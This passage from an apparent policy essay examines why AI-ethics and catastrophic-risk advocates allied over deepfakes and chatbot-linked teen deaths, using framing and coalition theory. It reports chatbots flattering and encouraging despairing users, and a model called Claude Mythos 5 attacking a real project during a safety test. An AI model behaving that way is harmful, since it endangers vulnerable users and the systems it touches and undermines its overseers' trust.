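But this focusing event did not produce an alliance. Birkland (2018) offers a possible reason in a later workshop paper, questioning whether an event makes the "real" problem clear and so speeds up the right policy. An event gives advocates better material, but they may use it to argue for different things. After Grok, women's groups, consumer groups and European lawmakers could all point to the same pictures while asking for different remedies.

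The chatbot deaths fit the definition less well, but they still brought the camps closer. Sewell Setzer died in February 2024, and the public learned about his case mainly through his mother's lawsuit that autumn. The slower pace may have helped. In a Center for Humane Technology podcast that November, *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?* (2024), the center's policy director and Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project discussed how the suit might change the industry's practices. So a broker and an ethics advocate were already working on the issue months before California's bills. When regulators react within days, as they did to Grok, advocates have less time to agree on a proposal and perhaps less need for one.

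### Deepfakes as an incompletely theorised agreement

Advocates can also agree on a proposal without agreeing on the reasons for it. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people in legal disputes agree on a result and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without settling fundamental principles. When they disagree about something abstract, they move to something more specific. For example, two judges might agree that the police needed a warrant to search a particular phone, even if one values privacy for its own sake and the other mainly distrusts the police.

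Stix and Maas proposed this approach for AI policy two years before the pause letter. They thought it suited urgent practical problems where people cannot settle the underlying disagreement soon. Deepfakes were such a problem in early 2024. Sexual images of schoolgirls were already circulating, and the dispute over whether AI would cause human extinction was not close to being settled.

Critch's letter followed Sunstein's method closely. It replaced the abstract question of which AI risk matters most with specific ones, such as whether knowingly spreading a harmful deepfake should be a crime, and people could sign it for their own reasons.

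Stix and Maas also listed four areas where such agreements looked promising: norms for publishing risky research, military uses of AI, disinformation, and protection from opaque systems that shape people's behaviour. The list has held up fairly well. The camps had already worked together on autonomous weapons, and the deepfake letter covered fake political speech. But the list omits sexual images and chatbots that befriend children. The closest item is behaviour-shaping systems, where the main worries were surveillance, manipulation and governments permanently fixing a society's values. The theory was better at predicting how the camps would cooperate than which subjects would unite them.

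Agreements of this kind have three weaknesses, according to Stix and Maas:

- **They can be brittle.** Because the partners skip the deeper argument, they may not know which future question will divide them.
- **They are stopgaps.** An early deal on one policy may cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to prefer another.
- **They can be vague.** If the partners agree only on broad values, they lose the chance to argue out their differences and get no policy in return.

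The deepfake alliance avoided vagueness because its members backed actual bills, but it may have had the other two problems. The bills that the December 2024 coalition supported left out the developer duties that had most attracted catastrophic-risk groups, and the coalition's narrow agreement did not extend to them. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026 is vaguer, because supporting it means endorsing only "the spirit" of 33 principles.

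These agreements are also weaker outside court, because an advocacy group that dislikes a clause can decline to sign. Judges on a panel, by contrast, have a strong reason to find common ground because they have to decide the case in front of them.

The case for cooperating at all rests partly on history. Stix and Maas contrast nanotechnology researchers, whose public quarrel in 2003 may have weakened their influence, with scientists who stayed united against anti-ballistic missile systems and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting them. They also cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists set shared rules for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Like the table above, these three chosen cases can illustrate the benefits of unity but cannot show how often united experts fail.

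### Frame bridging and the chatbot deaths

Sociologists who study protest movements pay more attention to how groups frame a problem, meaning how they explain what went wrong, who is to blame and what should be done. *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986) uses fieldwork with two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood movements to examine how an organisation's frame comes to fit the people it hopes to recruit. It defines frame alignment as a match in which a person's interests, values and beliefs become "congruent and complementary" with an organisation's activities, goals and ideology, a definition Snow and Benford (2000) later quoted.

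Frame bridging is one of the four ways this can happen. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) defines it as linking frames that are "ideologically congruent but structurally unconnected". This means that two groups already see an issue in compatible ways but have no organisation or channel that connects them. Bridging connects them without requiring either group to change its views.

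After the chatbot deaths, child-safety groups and ethics advocates thought companies had given children a dangerous product, while catastrophic-risk advocates thought companies were releasing systems they did not understand. Both sides believed that companies released their products too early and with too little outside scrutiny. Encode could therefore argue for both AB 1064 and SB 53 without asking either audience to adopt the other's main worry.

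Bridging differs from frame extension, in which a movement expands its own programme to include issues that potential supporters care about. Some of the Future of Life Institute's work looks more like extension. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports that the institute was a partner in an October 2026 conference on chatbots' psychological effects at the University of North Carolina, where its chief state affairs officer, Dalia Hashad, spoke of a "public health emergency". Benford and Snow cite studies in which extension caused quarrels inside movements over ideological purity, efficiency and turf. Donors who gave money to prevent extinction might reasonably ask why it is being spent on research into teenagers' friendships.

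The same research helps explain why some of the table's features matter to the public. People find a frame more credible when they can see evidence for it, and chat logs let anyone read what the product wrote. Credibility also depends on the speaker's standing. Peace groups in the 1980s invited former members of the defence establishment to their rallies, and bereaved parents have a similar authority on chatbots. A frame is also more persuasive when it matches people's daily lives. Many parents have watched a child talk to a chatbot, so warnings about chatbots are closer to their experience than warnings about superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet.

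Ketelaars (2016), in *What strikes the responsive chord*, found further support for this among protesters. Frames appealed to them more when they concerned everyday life and when they blamed a specific person or organisation instead of a general cause. A named company is therefore useful for mobilising supporters. Recruiting another advocacy group is a different task from persuading the public, and the deepfake alliance formed without a named company to blame.

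Research on framing also gives a reason for pessimism, because groups that agree about a problem often fight over its cause. Benford and Snow write that the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s split over whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated world order or one of the superpowers. They add that a group's diagnosis tends to limit the solutions it considers reasonable. Ethics advocates and catastrophic-risk advocates diagnose the chatbot deaths differently, so on this theory they should want different remedies.

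### Two diagnoses of the chatbot deaths

Ethics advocates blame the business model. Melodi Dinçer (2025), policy counsel at the Tech Justice Law Project, wrote that "AI" in chatbots for children stands for "artificial intimacy". She described companies racing to find new audiences for products that would not otherwise make money. On this account, the companies want lonely teenagers to become attached to their chatbots.

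*Racing to the Wrong Finish Line*, from the Center for Humane Technology, a broker organisation, argues that Character.AI had a "very clear business incentive" to feed users' conversations back into its language model. These conversations improved the model, which then attracted more of them. The company therefore added features that kept people talking, despite foreseeable risks. The center's *What Are AI Companion Chatbots?* contrasts this business, in which the conversations themselves are the valuable material, with the older one of selling advertisements. Common Sense Media largely agrees. Its representative, Torney (2025), testified to the US Senate that AI companions were "engineered to maximize user engagement".

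Catastrophic-risk advocates usually accept that companies have bad incentives, but add that developers cannot reliably control what their models do. Joseph Miller (2026) directs PauseAI UK, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. He wrote of Setzer's case, "This isn't just negligence," and argued that nobody at Character.AI had wanted the boy to die. Engineers train a neural network on vast amounts of data instead of writing a chatbot's behaviour line by line. "The behaviours that result aren't designed," Miller wrote, adding that developers discover them afterwards, often by accident.

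*Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots* (Milmo, 2025) reports that Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also thought Adam Raine's death showed fundamental problems with controlling AI and should serve as a warning about superintelligence. The article appeared on 8 September 2025, the date of the official list of supporters of AB 1064, the main bill about such deaths. Soares, a leading catastrophic-risk advocate, was therefore citing the death in his argument while catastrophic-risk organisations were not listed as supporters of the bill.

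The evidence supports both diagnoses, but for different incidents. Meta's leaked rules allowed "sensual" conversations with children, which was a decision rather than a failure of control. Companies can also run a separate program that detects suicidal messages and shows a crisis line, without solving the general problem of controlling AI. These facts favour the ethics camp. The British safety test favours the catastrophic-risk camp, because Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real project and no business interest of Anthropic's explains why.

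Chatbot flattery can result from both the incentive a company chooses and its failure to foresee everything the model will learn from it. A company may train a chatbot on answers that users like, because satisfied users return. The chatbot may then learn to agree with a person in despair, although nobody intended that.

The camps could test their diagnoses by comparing chatbots. If the business model is the main cause, chatbots from providers that earn nothing from longer conversations should fail vulnerable users much less often. If control is the main problem, such chatbots should still fail in surprising ways, even when their developers work hard to prevent it. Both diagnoses could be partly true, and researchers would need to separate the effects of a developer's motives from those of its skill and budget.

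Miller goes beyond the evidence when he argues that the flaws behind Setzer's death could cause a catastrophe for civilisation. Developers' failure to control a chatbot's conversation is a reason to doubt that they could control a much more capable system, but it does not show that such a system would seek power or escape. An ethics advocate can agree that today's chatbots are unpredictable and still reject the rest of his argument.

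### Why both diagnoses lead to testing and liability

Despite the pessimism of framing research, the two diagnoses lead to some of the same policies, such as testing before release. If a company profits from users' attachment, it has little reason to look for the harm that attachment does, so someone else should check. Fortune (2025) reported that lawyers and civil society groups did not want chatbot companies left to police themselves, and quoted Jain's view that giving chatbots to minors is "an inherently dangerous thing". If developers cannot predict a model's behaviour from its design, testing is the only way to find out what it does. Miller therefore wants companies to give safety researchers enough time with their most advanced models before release. He complains that Google gave the British institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public had it.

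The two camps might not run the same tests. Torney describes how Common Sense Media tested chatbots on self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content and mental health crises, using accounts made to look like teenagers'. Catastrophic-risk researchers would look for help with weapons, deception and attempts to avoid oversight. A model could pass either set of tests and fail the other. A law that requires "independent testing" can win support from both camps because it doesn't specify which tests to run, but a regulator with a limited budget would have to choose.

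Both views also support holding companies liable. Ethics advocates want companies to lose more money when they harm users than they earn from users' attachment. Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026) calls AI companions "unsafe and defective", terms used in product liability law. Jain took this idea to court, and The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Misaligned* (2026) credits her with filing the first wrongful-death cases against generative AI companies. Catastrophic-risk advocates see the prospect of paying damages as a reason for developers to hold back a model whose safety they cannot vouch for.

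Here the control diagnosis could inadvertently help a company accused of negligence, which might quote safety researchers to argue that nobody could have foreseen what its model would write. Product liability weakens that defence, because a product can be defective even if its maker meant no harm, though many courts still ask whether the danger was foreseeable. The defence also becomes less plausible with every published case, and by 2026 no chatbot company could credibly claim to be unaware that such conversations might go wrong.

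### Where the diagnoses part

Age checks matter more if the main problem is the business model than if it is developers' lack of control over their models. If the main wrong is exploiting children's need for attachment, a company has to know which users are children. But reliable checks may require identity documents or face scans, which many ethics advocates and digital-rights groups regard as surveillance. If the main problem is control, a user's age matters little, because an unpredictable model may also harm adults. Catastrophic-risk advocates may still support age checks as parents or allies, but their theory does not require them. The disagreement over age checks is therefore mostly among ethics advocates and their allies.

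Limits on what chatbots may say raise a similar difficulty. Ethics advocates and child-safety groups want rules against simulated romance, flattery and encouragement of self-harm. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to parts of SB 243 on free-speech grounds. Catastrophic-risk advocates care most about a much narrower kind of speech, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. Their diagnosis also suggests that companies will eventually break any strict rule about a model's output, even if they try hard to comply. A similar worry led Governor Newsom to conclude that AB 1064 was too strict, but a catastrophic-risk advocate could conclude that companies should not release the product.

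The two camps disagree most about models that have not yet harmed anyone. A wrongful-death suit requires a bereaved family and a company that can pay. The chatbot cases have both, but a catastrophe that killed millions of people or bankrupted the developer might not. Catastrophic-risk advocates therefore want limits on training or release before anyone is hurt, in addition to liability. Many ethics advocates see this as spending political effort on imagined victims while real ones wait for help. The chatbot deaths don't resolve this dispute, because they are evidence of present harm that catastrophic-risk advocates also see as a warning about the future.

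### Other explanations for the alliances

The explanations so far are based on the assumption that advocates united because their ideas were compatible. At least three less flattering explanations are also possible, and more than one may be true.

Common funders are the easiest to document, since donors concerned about catastrophic risk support Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the corporation behind the deepfake letter's website. This money probably helps explain why broker organisations exist and can afford to organise letters, but it explains much less well who signs them. No catastrophic-risk group registered support for AB 1064, though donors could easily have had several do so if they were directing the whole alliance.

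A donor may also choose a group because it already agrees with the donor. To help tell whether this happened or the funding changed the group's positions, researchers could compare each organisation's positions before and after its first grant with those of similar organisations that received nothing. The charge that funding changed positions would be much stronger if groups began to support catastrophic-risk bills only after the money arrived and stopped when it ran out. Grant agreements would show whether donors had attached conditions.

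Hostility to large companies explains some episodes better than others. Both camps' allies fought the industry's attempts to override state laws, and more than two dozen groups objected to OpenAI writing its own ballot measure. But the camps did not campaign together against Grok, even though it belonged to a huge company with a famous owner. In the Pentagon dispute, the American Civil Liberties Union and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute both took Anthropic's side. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 also did not drive away the ethics advocates who supported the bill.

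The best evidence on whether the alliance is mainly motivated by hostility to large companies would come from cases where size and harm do not go together, such as an anonymous programmer selling a nudify app. If the alliance pursues small offenders and open-source tools as firmly as it pursues OpenAI, that hostility cannot be its main motive. Bills that large companies support are another useful test. Groups from both camps backed one such bill, the Take It Down Act, in December 2024.

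Politicians may also have created the alliances by choosing a popular cause. Legislators want bills that pass, and voters dislike both sexual deepfakes and chatbots that harm teenagers. Advocates of every kind then endorse the bill because it is already advancing. The lopsided votes for the Take It Down Act and SB 243 fit this account. Popularity influenced some advocates too, as Connor Leahy's advice to start with deepfakes shows.

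But a bill's popularity does not explain which advocates supported it. SB 243 was extremely popular with legislators, yet its last official list had only three supporters. SB 53 attracted dozens of organisations from several movements, even though it dealt with remote dangers that rarely sway voters. Politicians seem to have decided which bills could pass, while brokers and the bills' contents did more to determine which advocates supported them.

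Drafts and correspondence could help show whether legislators or advocates led. If legislators led, the first joint letters and meetings should come after a bill's introduction, and more organisations should join once it looks likely to pass. If advocates led, their shared proposals should appear before any legislator adopts them. The deepfake letter of February 2024 fits the pattern of advocates leading, because its signers agreed on demands that Congress later adopted only in part. The order is harder to establish for AB 1064, because its sponsor, Common Sense Media, probably helped draft it.
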